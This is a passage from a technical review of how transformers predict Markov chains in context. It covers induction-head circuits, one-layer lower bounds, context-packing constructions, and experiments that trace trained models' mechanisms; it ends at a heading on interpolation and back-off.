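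Bigram prediction involves three tokens: the current one, an earlier copy of it, and the token that followed that copy. Ordinary attention compares tokens in pairs, but two layers are enough because the first stores at each position the token before it, and the second compares that stored token with the current one. In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) design a form of attention that scores every triple of tokens. They prove that one layer of it can solve related tasks, such as composing two functions, that a small ordinary layer cannot, though it takes more computing time than ordinary attention.

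### How large one layer would have to be

Sanford and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size of any one-layer transformer that solves the copying task. For sequences of length T, even with only three different tokens, h·d·p must be at least a constant times T, where h is the number of heads, d is the length of the vectors and p is the number of bits of precision in the network's numbers.

The proof treats the transformer as a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of b bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and b. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the i-th bit. Alice doesn't know i, so the message needs at least b bits. With fewer bits, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give the wrong answer for one of them when i is a position where they differ.

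Alice and Bob now build a sequence together. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the i-th bit and a 0 in every other odd position, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1 0 1 1 and Bob has the number 3, they get

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The token after the earlier question mark is Alice's third bit, so a transformer that solves the copying task outputs the answer Bob needs.

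Each head's output at the last position is a fraction. The numerator is the sum of the values at all positions, weighted by the exponentials of their scores, and the denominator is the sum of the weights. Each sum splits into a part from Alice's positions and a part from Bob's. With only one layer, the scores and values at Alice's positions depend only on Alice's bits, because the query always comes from a question mark. For each head, Alice can therefore send Bob the weighted average of the values at her positions, which is d numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Rounding each number to a few times p bits is accurate enough for Bob to complete the fraction, so the message is at most a constant times h·d·p bits long. It must contain at least b = (T − 1)/2 bits, so h·d·p must be at least a constant times T.

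The argument fails when there is a second layer. The previous-token head in the first layer copies Bob's tokens into Alice's positions, so Alice can no longer compute the sums without knowing i. The induction circuit depends on this same copying step.

Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, vectors of constant length and O(log T) bits of precision. The product of these three quantities then grows like log T, whereas with one layer it must grow at least like T, which is why Sanford and colleagues call the gap exponential. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes it as a gap in the hidden dimension, but the theorem concerns the product. For one layer with a single head and O(log T) bits of precision, the theorem implies that the dimension must grow at least like T/log T.

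The theorem is about copying the latest successor, but it also applies to counting. In the sequences that Alice and Bob build, the question mark has occurred only once before, so the counting estimate gives all the probability to the bit that followed it. Add-one smoothing gives that bit 1/2 and the other two tokens 1/4 each, so Bob can still read off the answer. A one-layer model that came close to either estimate on every sequence would have to obey the same bound.

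### What the bound leaves possible

The bound does not rule out one large layer, because a large enough layer can carry the whole sequence to the last position, where a large enough MLP can do the counting. The bound also does not apply if the numbers have unlimited precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) explains that a softmax layer can then pack the entire input into the digits of a number, and a large enough MLP can compute any function of it.

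One attention layer of constant size can recognise palindromes if its precision grows in proportion to the sequence length, although with low precision its vectors would have to get longer. For the copying task, higher precision isn't enough. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that, even with infinite precision, the number of heads, the vector length or the size of the MLP must grow at least like some power of a measure of the task's complexity. The measure treats part of the input as a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each case, and it is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. They apply the theorem to function composition and similar tasks, but it also applies to Alice and Bob's sequences, where Alice's strings are the rules and Bob's b possible numbers are the cases. The strings produce all 2^b patterns, so at least one of the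 three sizes must grow at least like some power of T.

These results all describe trade-offs. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this kind do not establish that a given number of heads fails at every dimension and precision. They are also worst-case bounds, which apply to models that must be right on every sequence. In Alice and Bob's sequences, the final token has occurred only once before, which almost never happens in a long sequence from a random three-token chain. The theorem therefore does not rule out a small one-layer model that fails on such sequences but has a low average loss in the Markov chain task.

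Training experiments provide separate evidence. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random Markov chains, with sequences of 100 tokens and vectors of length 16. The models' predictions got no better than those based on single-token frequencies. This held with or without MLPs and with absolute or relative positions, and training for eight times as long brought no notable improvement. Sanford and colleagues also mention earlier work in which two-layer models could learn a related task but one-layer models were hard to train successfully.

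The lower bound cannot explain why the one-layer model fails at this size. With 32-bit numbers, one head and vectors of length 16, the product is 512, while the proof requires Alice to send only about 50 bits. Some one-layer network of these dimensions might do better by packing tokens into the digits of its numbers, but nothing suggests that training finds such a solution. Two-layer models of the same width, trained on the same task, come close to the Bayes-optimal loss.

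## How does a transformer match contexts longer than one token?

The circuit described so far compares one stored token with the current one, which is enough for an order-1 chain. In a chain of order k, an earlier position is useful only if the k tokens before it match the last k tokens of the sequence in order. If the running example, A B A C A B B A, came from an order-2 chain, the matching head should attend only to position 4, which follows the one earlier B A. It should not attend to position 6, which also follows an A, because the token before that A is a C.

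Rajaraman and colleagues define an order-k induction head as one whose attention at a position is highest if and only if the k tokens before that position exactly match the last k tokens of the sequence. With a large enough β, such a head outputs the counting estimate for contexts of k tokens. The definition does not specify the margin between an exact match and a near miss, which varies greatly between constructions.

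The constructions also differ in how they bring k earlier tokens to one position. Of the five compared in the table, two use only attention, and the other three also need MLPs and layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads | Vector length | Extra components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copying head per context token (Rajaraman and colleagues) | 2 | k, then 1 | (k + 2)V + k + 1 | none |
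| Doubling the window (Rajaraman and colleagues) | 1 + ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ | 1 per layer | at most 2k(V + 1) + V | none |
| Packing in two separate layers (Rajaraman and colleagues) | 3 | 1 per layer | 6V + 3 | MLPs, layer normalisation |
| Packing with two heads side by side (*What One Cannot, Two Can*) | 2 | 2, then 1 | 6V + 3 | MLPs, layer normalisation |
| Packing with one head (*What One Cannot, Two Can*) | 2 | 1 per layer | 6V + 3 | MLPs that rebuild part of the context, layer normalisation |

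### Copying tokens separately

The most direct method gives every context token its own previous-token head. Head 1 reads the token one step back, head 2 reads the token two steps back, and so on up to k, and each head writes its token into its own block of the vector. At order 2, position 6 of the example separately stores its own B, the A before it and the C before that. The matching head then compares the two contexts block by block, and its score is the number of places where they agree. An exact match scores k points and anything else scores at most k − 1, so the margin is one point however long the context is. At moderate β, partial matches also affect the prediction, which matters for rare contexts. In 2024, Nichani, Damian and Lee used two-layer models with k heads for a more general task, in which the k earlier tokens that matter need not be the last k.

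This construction needs k heads and a vector that grows by V + 1 entries for each extra context token. The doubling construction replaces the extra heads with extra layers. At each position, the first layer's head splits its attention equally between that position and the one before it, and writes the sum of the two tokens into a new block. Position 8 then holds its own token, A, and the sum A + B. Subtracting A from the sum recovers B, and since subtraction is linear, the matching head's matrices can do it later. The next layer's head does the same with the position two steps back, which by then also holds two tokens. Position 8 now stores the last four tokens, A B B A, and each further layer doubles the number stored.

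Each position needs its own token and the k tokens before it. Collecting them takes ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ copying layers, and a matching layer follows. Rajaraman and colleagues give ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ as the total, which seems to leave out the matching layer. Their formula gives one layer at k = 1, and at k = 6 it gives three, which contradicts a lower bound in the same paper. The table therefore counts one more layer than their formula.

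### Packing the context into one vector

A single head can also collect the whole context at once if it weights the tokens unequally. With equal weights, A B and B A would have the same average. If the head's score rises by ln 3 with every step back and is very low beyond the k-th token, the softmax produces weights in the proportions 1, 3, 9 and so on, from 1 for the most recent token to 3^(k−1) for the oldest. For k = 3, the actual weights are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13, but the common factor of 1/13 makes no difference here.

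These weights preserve the order because a number can be written as a sum of distinct powers of 3 in at most one way. If the entry for A in a packed vector is 10, it can only be 9 + 1, so the oldest and the most recent of the three tokens were both A.

The head still has to compare packed vectors. In the running example, the current context, B A, has weight 3 on B and 1 on A, which gives the vector (1, 3, 0). The table shows the key at every position with two predecessors.

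| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own token | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Two tokens before it | A B | B A | A C | C A | A B | B B |
| Packed vector | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Dot product with (1, 3, 0) | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

The ordinary dot product picks the wrong position. The exact match at position 4 scores 10, but B B at position 8 scores 12, because a repeated token puts all its weight into one entry and makes a longer vector. Cosine similarity removes this advantage by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A B and B A, the same tokens in reverse order, have a similarity of 6/10 = 0.6. Only an exact match reaches 1, because the entries of every packed vector add up to the same total (4 for k = 2), so two packed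 vectors that point in the same direction are identical.

Layer normalisation does the division. It divides by the standard deviation rather than the Euclidean length, so the construction appends a sign-reversed copy to each vector, which makes the mean zero and the standard deviation proportional to the length. The copy doubles the number of entries in the vector, and the 6V + 3 in the first table doesn't include this doubling. Packing mainly saves heads. Even without the copy, it gives vectors with fewer entries than separate copying heads do only from order 4 upwards.

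The earliest positions can produce false matches. If a sequence starts with A A, position 2 has a single predecessor, and the softmax gives that A all the weight. The packed vector then points in the same direction as the one for the context A A, so the head would count a false match. Rajaraman and colleagues add an entry that is larger at positions with k predecessors, and the matching head uses it to exclude positions with fewer. A variant in *What One Cannot, Two Can* keeps the false matches, but there are at most k of them, so their effect vanishes as the sequence grows.

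### The price of packing is precision

The nearest miss in the table has a similarity of 0.95, already close to 1, and the margin shrinks quickly with k. Take a context made up of k A's. Its nearest rival has the same older tokens but a B as the most recent one, because the most recent token carries the least weight. If W is the sum of the weights, the rival's packed vector is (W − 1, 1), and its similarity to the context is

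(W − 1) / √((W − 1)² + 1), with W = (3^k − 1)/2.

The third column of the next table gives the factor by which the matching head must multiply the similarities to score an exact match 10 points above this rival. For a context seen once in a sequence of a few hundred tokens, a lead of about that size is needed to keep the leak near 1%.

| Order k | 1 minus the rival's similarity | Factor for a 10-point lead |
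| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.051 | 195 |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 0.00033 | 30,000 |
| 8 | 0.00000005 | 215 million |

With separate copying heads, the factor is 10 at every order, but with packing, each extra context token divides the margin by about nine, so the similarities need about 3.2 more bits of accuracy. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the normalised vectors of two different contexts are always at least 3^(−k) apart, and they estimate that using a number of bits per parameter proportional to log T + k keeps the error at O(1/T). Short contexts need little precision. At order 8, however, the margin in the table is smaller than the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 (about 0.00000006), so a network using this format could not reliably distinguish a rival that close from an exact match.

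The margin is also smallest for contexts that share only the older token with the current context. In the example, B B is such a context and has a similarity of 0.95, while C A, which shares the most recent token, has a similarity of 0.1. When attention leaks, it therefore goes to contexts that are usually worse guides to the next token.

### Doing without the third layer

At each position, the matching head needs a packed query vector that encodes the last k tokens, including the current one, and a packed key vector that encodes the k tokens before the current one. Rajaraman and colleagues compute each vector in a separate layer and use a third layer for the comparison. The first improvement in *What One Cannot, Two Can* is to compute both vectors in the same layer with two heads, since neither depends on the other.

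The second improvement removes one of these heads. The remaining head packs the k tokens before each position, and an MLP works out the other vector from the result. In the arithmetic of the packing, this is like shifting the digits of a number. Multiplying the packed vector by 3 raises each token's weight to the next power. The oldest token now has weight 3^k and must go, and the position's own token comes in with weight 1:

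new vector = 3 × old vector − 3^k × (oldest token) + (own token).

The MLP has to identify the oldest token before subtracting it. That token's weight, 3^(k−1), exceeds the sum of the other weights, (3^(k−1) − 1)/2. If the MLP subtracts this sum from every entry and sets negative results to zero, only the oldest token's entry is nonzero, and layer normalisation scales it to 1.

At position 8 of the example, the two preceding tokens are B and B, so the packed vector is (0, 4, 0). The threshold for k = 2 is 1. Subtracting it gives (−1, 3, −1), the ReLU leaves (0, 3, 0), and normalisation gives (0, 1, 0), which correctly identifies the oldest token as B. The rebuilt vector is

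3 × (0, 4, 0) − 9 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0) = (1, 3, 0),

the packed form of B A. The second attention layer can now compare it with the keys as before. The number of parameters in this network depends on the vocabulary and the sequence length but not on k. A longer context changes only the values of the weights and the precision they need.

"Two layers" here means two attention layers. Between them, the construction has three MLP layers, each with its own normalisation, or two if the second attention layer also normalises its queries and keys. An ordinary transformer has one MLP block there, so the result shows that two attention layers suffice when there are extra MLP layers between them.

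One attention layer is not enough for longer contexts either, unless it is very large. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with another communication argument, for contexts of two tokens. Alice and Bob each hold a list of m bits, and they interleave them as

2 a₁ b₁ 2 a₂ b₂ … 2 a_m b_m 2 1.

The final context, 2 1, occurred earlier wherever Alice's bit was 1, and the next token was Bob's corresponding bit. The estimated probability of a 1 is therefore above zero only if both lists have a 1 in the same place, and Alice and Bob must exchange at least m bits to find that out. So if the layer uses numbers with O(log T) bits and is accurate to within 1/(3T), the number of heads plus the vector length must grow at least like T/log T. The bound of Sanford and colleagues for the copying task limits only the product of heads, vector length and precision, so it would still allow both the number of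 heads and the vector length to grow only as fast as the square root of T.

### What attention alone cannot match

The wrong winner in the dot-product row of the example is no accident of the weights 1 and 3. Consider a two-layer model without MLPs or normalisation, whose only copying head attends by position, with weight a on the token one step back and b on the token two steps back. The matching head's score is linear in what the copying head wrote. For a position preceded by an older token m₂ and a newer token m₁, the score is

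a·Q(m₁) + b·Q(m₂),

where Q(m) is the score that the current query gives to token m. (Terms for the position's own token and its distance also enter, but they don't depend on the context.) If the current context is B A, an exact match scores a·Q(A) + b·Q(B). This can't be more than (a + b) times the larger of Q(A) and Q(B), and that is exactly the score of the context A A or B B. Some repeated context therefore always ties with the exact match or beats it, whatever the query is. A single copying head of this kind cannot support an exact order-2 induction head in a two-layer, attention-only model, and longer contexts fail for the same reason.

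A second copying head solves the problem by putting the two tokens in separate blocks, each with its own Q. Normalisation solves it by removing the extra vector length of repeated contexts.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a broader bound for any number of layers and heads. They assume that attention in every layer except the last depends only on positions, not on the tokens. Each vector is then a linear function of the tokens and holds a countable number of independent combinations of past tokens. This number starts at one, for the position's own token. A layer with H heads multiplies it by at most H + 1, since the residual stream keeps the existing vector and each head adds one weighted average of vectors. If the product of these H + 1 factors over all layers before the last is k − 2 or less, the last layer cannot contain an order-k induction head.

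With one head per layer, this bound rules out two-layer models for order 4 and above, and three-layer models for order 6 and above. For order k, a two-layer model needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer, and the copying construction uses k. For order 3 and above, the doubling construction uses at most one more layer than the bound requires, so the minimum depth is nearly settled for attention-only models that attend by position.

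The assumption has some support. Rajaraman and colleagues trained an attention-only model on an order-1 chain and averaged its first-layer attention over 100 sequences. The attention fell almost entirely on the previous token and barely varied with the input. In models with two heads at order 2 and three heads at order 3, some heads' patterns did vary, which they attributed to limited training. The bound also applies only to the order-k induction head. An attention-only model could in principle compute the counting estimate another way, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether such a way exists.

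### Which of these circuits does training find?

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about models with one head per layer. Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only transformers on sequences of length 200 from random order-2 Markov chains with three tokens. With three heads per layer, the loss went through a series of plateaus that correspond to simpler predictors, then came close to the Bayes optimum. With one head per layer, the models did no better than bigram prediction.

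Rajaraman and colleagues found that single-head models could learn chains of much higher order. Their two-layer models learned chains of order 2 and 4, and their three-layer models learned orders 2, 4 and 8, the highest they tried. They trained three models for each setting and measured the gap to the optimal loss.

These models, however, followed the architecture of GPT-2, with MLPs and layer normalisation, while those of Edelman and colleagues had only attention. The GPT-2-style models were trained for up to 25,000 steps, on chains with two tokens instead of three. Rajaraman and colleagues stress that their results hold for models "trained for sufficiently long".

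The architecture probably matters most. If the copying head attends by position, an attention-only model with one head per layer has no exact order-2 circuit, and more training would not create one. This follows from the argument about repeated contexts, but not from the published bound alone, which starts at order 4 for two layers. With MLPs and normalisation, a circuit exists at every order. The two-layer models that succeeded at order 4 and the three-layer models that succeeded at order 8 exceeded what the bound allows, so they must have used their nonlinear parts, attention that depends on the tokens, or a method other than exact matching.

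Training time may still explain part of the failure. An inexact head could favour some of the right contexts and predict slightly better than a bigram model, yet the single-head models of Edelman and colleagues showed no gain at all. A long training run on order-2 chains with single-head, attention-only models would separate the two causes, but neither paper reports one. The attention-only models that Rajaraman and colleagues describe for orders 2 and 3 had two and three heads in the first layer, respectively.

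A loss close to the optimum is also weaker evidence at high orders than it looks. A binary chain of order 8 has 256 contexts, so each occurs only about four times on average in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the longest that Rajaraman and colleagues tried. With so few observations, even the best predictor's probabilities stay fairly close to 1/2, and confusing a few similar contexts would raise the loss only slightly.

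*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence for packing from a model with two layers and one head per layer, trained on order-3 chains. The model's first-layer attention increases with distance over the three preceding positions, then drops to zero. The construction predicts this unusual pattern, whereas a previous-token head would attend most to the nearest position. The second layer's attention closely resembles that of an ideal order-3 induction head. Attention maps cannot show whether the MLP between the layers rebuilds the missing vector in the way the construction does.

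Proofs about training are much more limited than proofs about what a network can represent. The same paper proves that gradient descent finds the induction head for order 1, but in a simplified model where training adjusts only the first layer's position scores and, in a separate stage, the second layer's attention scale. The proof assumes that the MLP already produces the right output. For longer contexts, *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen et al., 2024) proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of training in infinitely small steps, leads a transformer with two attention layers to a generalised induction head. That model has several attention heads, so the result doesn't explain how a single-head model learns to pack its context.

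## Do trained transformers use this circuit, and how close do they come to exact counting?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find different weights that make the same predictions. To find out what a trained model does, researchers compare its outputs with a known predictor's, look at where its heads attend, or change vectors inside the network and measure the effect on the prediction.

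### What outputs, attention maps and interventions can show

To compare outputs, one averages the KL divergence between the model's predictions and a reference predictor's over many sequences. A small average means that the model behaves like the reference on sequences of that kind, but even an exact match doesn't identify the mechanism. For example, two different programs can predict the next token in the running example, A B A C A B B A. One finds every position that follows an earlier A and averages the tokens there, as the induction head does. The other keeps nine running totals, one for each pair of tokens, and reads off the row for A at the end. Both output (0, 2/3, 1/3), and they agree on every other sequence too. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) also trained a network with no induction head that approached bigram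 prediction by pooling information about all pairs into one vector.

Attention maps narrow the possibilities by showing which positions each head reads. A program that keeps running totals has to read the whole sequence, whereas the induction head concentrates on positions 2, 4 and 6 of the example. But the map doesn't show what the head copies from those positions. It would look the same whether the head copied each position's own token (B, C and B), which gives the counting estimate, or the stored previous tokens (A, A and A), which are useless for the prediction.

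An intervention replaces a vector inside the network while it runs. If the prediction changes, the network was using that vector. An unchanged prediction is weaker evidence that the vector was unused, because the network may carry the same information in two places, and replacing only one would have no effect. If the replacement is a vector of zeros, it may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so part of the change in the prediction comes from the unfamiliar input. Even an intervention that works cleanly shows only that a block matters, not what it computes.

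### Attention-only models with two and three tokens

Edelman and colleagues trained their two-layer models on sequences of 100 tokens and measured the predictions for the last token. Their loss curves are easier to read next to the values that simple predictors would reach. The values below give the average KL divergence from the true row for chains with two tokens and a flat prior, weighting each row by how often the chain visits it.

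| Predictor (two tokens) | Average KL from the true row, in nats |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform distribution | 0.21 |
| Single-token frequencies, long sequence | 0.08 |
| Add-one smoothing, 100 tokens | 0.01 |

The last value follows from a rule of thumb. A row has V − 1 free probabilities, and estimating each one from N(u) observations costs about 1/(2N(u)) nats. A context that makes up a share s of the sequence has about sT observations, so its row costs (V − 1)/(2sT), and that row is the relevant one a share s of the time. The s cancels, and the sum over all V contexts is

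V(V − 1) / (2T).

With a vocabulary of three tokens and 100 positions, this gives 0.03. The rule gives too high a value when each context has only a few observations, but it explains why larger vocabularies need longer sequences. Edelman and colleagues used sequences of 200 tokens for chains with a vocabulary of eight, and they note that the required length grows roughly with the square of the vocabulary size.

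In the paper's runs with two, three or eight tokens, the loss ends near the Bayes-optimal level. At the end of training, the model's divergence from the add-one predictor shrinks, while its divergence from the single-token predictor grows. Ten random seeds with three tokens gave the same result, and adding MLPs made the curves slightly noisier without changing the outcome. The paper presents these results as curves and does not state the size of the remaining gap.

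The reference in these plots is the smoothed estimate rather than raw counts. The two are close here because, with three tokens and about 33 observations of the current context, smoothing gives the uniform distribution a weight of 8%, which moves a frequency of 0.60 to 0.58.

Edelman and colleagues rely on attention maps as evidence for the mechanism and didn't intervene on the network. At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, with a weight of about 0.01 on each of the 100 positions. By the end, the maps match their construction: each position in the first layer attends to the one before it, and in the second layer the last token, a 2 in their example, attends to the tokens that followed earlier 2s. They caution that the second layer's attention depends on the first layer's output, so the same second-layer weights could produce a very different map with a different first layer.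 The maps are still fairly strong evidence here, because a model without MLPs has little other machinery and a one-layer model fails. They would be weaker evidence for a model with MLPs, which could recode the information between the two attention layers.

### Cutting connections in a ten-token model

Gibson and colleagues studied such a model, with two layers, one MLP per layer and vectors of length 64. They trained it on 256-token sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains over ten tokens, with the rows of their transition matrices drawn from a flat prior. When the set is large enough, the model goes through a phase in which it also predicts sequences from new chains about as well as add-one smoothing does. The results here are from that phase, in a model trained on 1,024 chains.

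They compute three quantities from the attention weights:

- The previous-token parameter is the average weight that a position gives to the one before it. It is close to 0 for a head that spreads its attention evenly and 1 for a perfect previous-token head.
- The induction parameter is the average total weight on positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current token. Even attention already scores about 0.1 with ten tokens, since roughly a tenth of all positions qualify. A perfect head scores about 0.96, because the first occurrence of each token has nothing to match.
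- The effective number of positions is e^H, where H is the entropy of the attention weights at the last position. A head that attends evenly to m positions scores m, so a perfect previous-token head scores 1 and a perfect matching head scores about 26 on these sequences.

The effective number measures how widely attention spreads but not where it falls, so a head that attended to 26 wrong positions would also score 26. In the generalising phase, the first layer has a high previous-token parameter and its effective number of positions drops sharply. The second layer has a high induction parameter and its effective number also falls. Together, these measurements match the two-layer circuit.

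Gibson and colleagues then tested, in two stages, which connections the model needs. The residual stream carries each block's output to every later block, so the network can be treated as a graph of these connections. There are 23 of them, counting the inputs to queries, keys and values separately.

1. Run the model on 512 sequences and store the vector that passes along every connection. Then, for one connection at a time, replace that vector with its average over the 512 sequences, and measure the KL divergence between the original and the altered predictions. Keep the connections whose normalised effect exceeds 0.25.
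2. Cut all the other connections at once, and check whether the model still works. Then add or remove single connections to see whether the result improves or gets worse.

The average keeps whatever is common to all sequences and removes what is specific to one. For instance, if it replaces the input to the second layer's queries, the queries no longer depend on the current token, but the vector stays in the range that the layer normally receives. The second stage removes all the omitted connections, so information can no longer travel by a parallel route.

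The circuit that came out matches tokens and averages their successors, but it runs along different connections from the textbook version.

| Second attention layer | Source in the textbook circuit | Main source in the traced circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | the current token | first MLP |
| Keys | first attention layer (the previous token) | first MLP |
| Values | the token at each position | first MLP |

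The first MLP receives a position's own token and, from the first attention layer, the token before it. Its output can therefore carry everything that the queries, keys and values need. Gibson and colleagues suggest that it cleans up the pair or converts it into a more convenient form, but their experiment doesn't settle which. The attention-only models of Edelman and colleagues show that the task doesn't require this step. After the second attention layer, the averaged vectors reach the output both directly and through the second MLP. Gibson and colleagues found that adding the direct connection in the second stage improved the restricted model considerably. The second MLP comes after the averaging, so it could turn the frequencies into logarithms.

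The model keeps much of its performance when all connections outside the final circuit are cut. Removing any connection from the circuit makes the predictions worse, and adding any other helps little. The restricted model's predictions still differ somewhat from the original's, so the circuit approximates the network well but doesn't fully explain it. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit at the point in training where the model came closest to add-one smoothing, which is the most favourable moment for finding it. The same behavioural phases appeared when they varied the architecture and the data, except in a one-layer model, but those variants may behave similarly without using the same connections.

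All three methods indicate that this small model learns a statistical induction head in training. The attention map alone would have been misleading about how the head gets its inputs.

### Short sequences, long sequences and unfamiliar tokens

Early in a sequence, the counts are too small for raw counting to work well, and D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained models follow smoothed estimates instead. How closely models match exact counting is therefore a question about longer sequences, where *Learning Source Structure* gives the most precise measurements. One of its tasks uses 64 tokens. The rows of each chain's transition matrix are drawn independently, except that they share one setting for how lopsided they are. With two layers, the model's expected loss exceeded that of the Bayes-optimal predictor by at most 0.087 bits per token (0.06 nats). With four layers and the same amount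 of training data, the largest gap was 0.037 bits in one run and 0.041 in another.

When a token appears for the first time, there are no earlier transitions from it to count. In this 64-token task, other contexts carry almost no information about the new one, so the right prediction is uniform, and the transformer's loss was within 0.0005 bits of the uniform distribution's. In a second task, all the rows of a chain were reshaped versions of one common distribution, so what followed other tokens was informative. After 64 tokens, the transformer's loss when predicting what follows a new token was 0.793 bits lower than the uniform distribution's, whereas counting transitions alone would have given no improvement.

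If training applies the loss at every position, as is standard, the model also learns to predict at every shorter length, so only longer sequences test extrapolation. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gives a partial check, using a transformer trained on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains at length 400. On order-1 sequences, the model's KL divergence from bigram prediction stayed low and almost flat as the length varied.

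At lengths beyond those in training, the previous-token head is a likely weak point. It always has a single match, so a scale that lets 1% of its attention leak to other tokens at position 100 would let 9% leak at position 1,000 and about half at position 10,000. The matching head is less affected when the context is common, because it then has many matches. Distances beyond the training length are a separate difficulty. The model of Edelman and colleagues learns one vector for each distance, so it has no trained vector for longer distances. The model of Gibson and colleagues computes its position information with a fixed formula that is defined at any distance, but the model is still untrained at those distances.

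### Chains unlike those in training

A model that has learned to add 1 to every count will presumably still do so when the chains come from a different prior. If a context has appeared 33 times, always followed by the same one of three possible tokens, add-one smoothing gives that token a probability of 0.94. Adding 0.1 to each count instead, which would be right for a prior that strongly favors lopsided distributions, gives 0.99.

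*Learning Source Structure* measured the effect of such a mismatch in a simpler case, where the tokens are independent coin flips. One model learned from coins whose probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another from coins with any probability between 0 and 1. On the same test sequences, all from coins with 0.2 or 0.8, the second model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits higher, almost exactly the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayes-optimal predictors. The experiment has no transitions to count, but it suggests that a model keeps the prior it learned in training when the test data change.

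Edelman and colleagues made a larger change, training on matrices whose columns also sum to 1 and testing on ordinary random matrices. The training matrices make all tokens equally common in the long run, so single-token frequencies are uninformative and the model can only improve by using transitions. What it learned carried over to the ordinary chains. Models did slightly better on the test when a quarter of their training sequences consisted of independent random tokens.

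In some tasks, a model that only counted transitions would be far from optimal. In one task from *Learning Source Structure*, each of 16 labels stands for a hidden pair, with one part taking 2 values and the other 8. The two parts follow separate Markov chains, and the assignment of pairs to labels changes with every sequence. A counter that ignores the hidden structure has to estimate 240 free probabilities, but the structure has only 58. After 1,024 tokens, the divergences from the true distribution were as follows:

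| Predictor | KL from the truth, in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Add-one smoothing over the 16 labels | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayes-optimal predictor | 0.038 |

The small models were slightly worse than counting, and the large ones had about a third of counting's error. These measurements cover only outputs, so they don't show which circuit the large models use, but they do rule out plain transition counting over the labels.

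Output comparisons are most informative in cases like this, where two mechanisms would give different answers. In another such test from the same paper, the model learned a fixed code in which each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of 8-valued parts, and each part follows its own Markov chain. The test sequences came from the same kind of source, but with the 64 labels shuffled. A shuffled sequence is still an ordinary Markov chain, so a predictor that counts token pairs would converge on the right answer with enough data. The divergence from the truth of a predictor that assumes the old code should instead level off, at 2.237 bits on average for one class of chains. After 1,024 tokens, the divergence was 2.299 bits for the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution, which assumes the old code, and 2.309 bits for the transformer, so the model had evidently not learned a general-purpose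 counter.

Any method that pools all past transitions predicts less well after the chain changes. In another test, the source switched to new transition matrices after 256 tokens without any signal. By token 1,024, a counter would still draw about a quarter of its evidence from the old chain. When both parts of the code got new matrices, the trained transformer's loss was 0.350 bits higher than without the switch. The predicted increase was 0.345 bits, twice the increase from changing one part. The model was trained only on unchanging chains, where there is no reason to discount old evidence.

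Performance on slowly mixing chains is harder to judge from published averages. Suppose there are two tokens, each followed by itself with probability 0.99. A 100-token sequence contains about one switch on average, and many contain none. At the first switch, the context contains no transitions from the new token, so add-one smoothing gives both tokens a probability of 1/2, a divergence of 0.64 nats from the true distribution. Under a flat prior, only about one chain in 10,000 has two tokens this persistent. Even a large error on such chains would therefore hardly affect the average loss, so measuring it requires a separate test set.

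Changing the number of tokens is harder still, because a standard model has no trained vectors for tokens it never saw. Lepage and colleagues got around this by encoding the tokens differently. With a code built from permutations, a model trained on a single Markov chain could still generalise. With a code built from random orthogonal vectors, a model trained on one type of chain also handled chains with a different number of tokens and different patterns of allowed transitions. Both codes prevent the model from tying its predictions to particular tokens, so it must rely on matches in the sequence. They also report that the task was surprisingly hard to learn with the ordinary next-token loss alone.

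## What do models predict when the current context has rarely occurred?

Counting works well when the current context has occurred many times, but long contexts rarely recur. An order-k chain over V tokens has V^k contexts, while a sequence of T tokens contains T − k observations. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and order 3, each context occurs about once on average in a sequence of 1,000 tokens. With five tokens and order 2, there are 25 contexts, and each occurs about 1.2 times on average in a sequence of 32 tokens. If all 25 were equally common, then in roughly 29% of sequences the current context would have no earlier occurrence, and so no successor to count.

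The counting estimator is undefined for a context without a successor. For a context with only a few, it gives probability zero to every token that has not yet followed it. Suppose the context's row is a random draw from the flat prior over five tokens. After one observation, there is a 2/3 chance that the next token to follow the context will be a different one, to which counting gives no probability. After N observations, the chance of a token that has not yet followed the context is

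V(V − 1) / ((N + V)(N + V − 1)),

which is still 22% after five observations and 10% after ten. Each such token costs the counting estimator an infinite loss.

Add-α smoothing removes the zero probabilities, and it is optimal when the rows of the transition matrix are drawn independently. But for a context that has never occurred, it predicts the uniform distribution. This is a poor guess for English, where the word after an unfamiliar pair depends a good deal on the second word alone.

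### Interpolation and back-off

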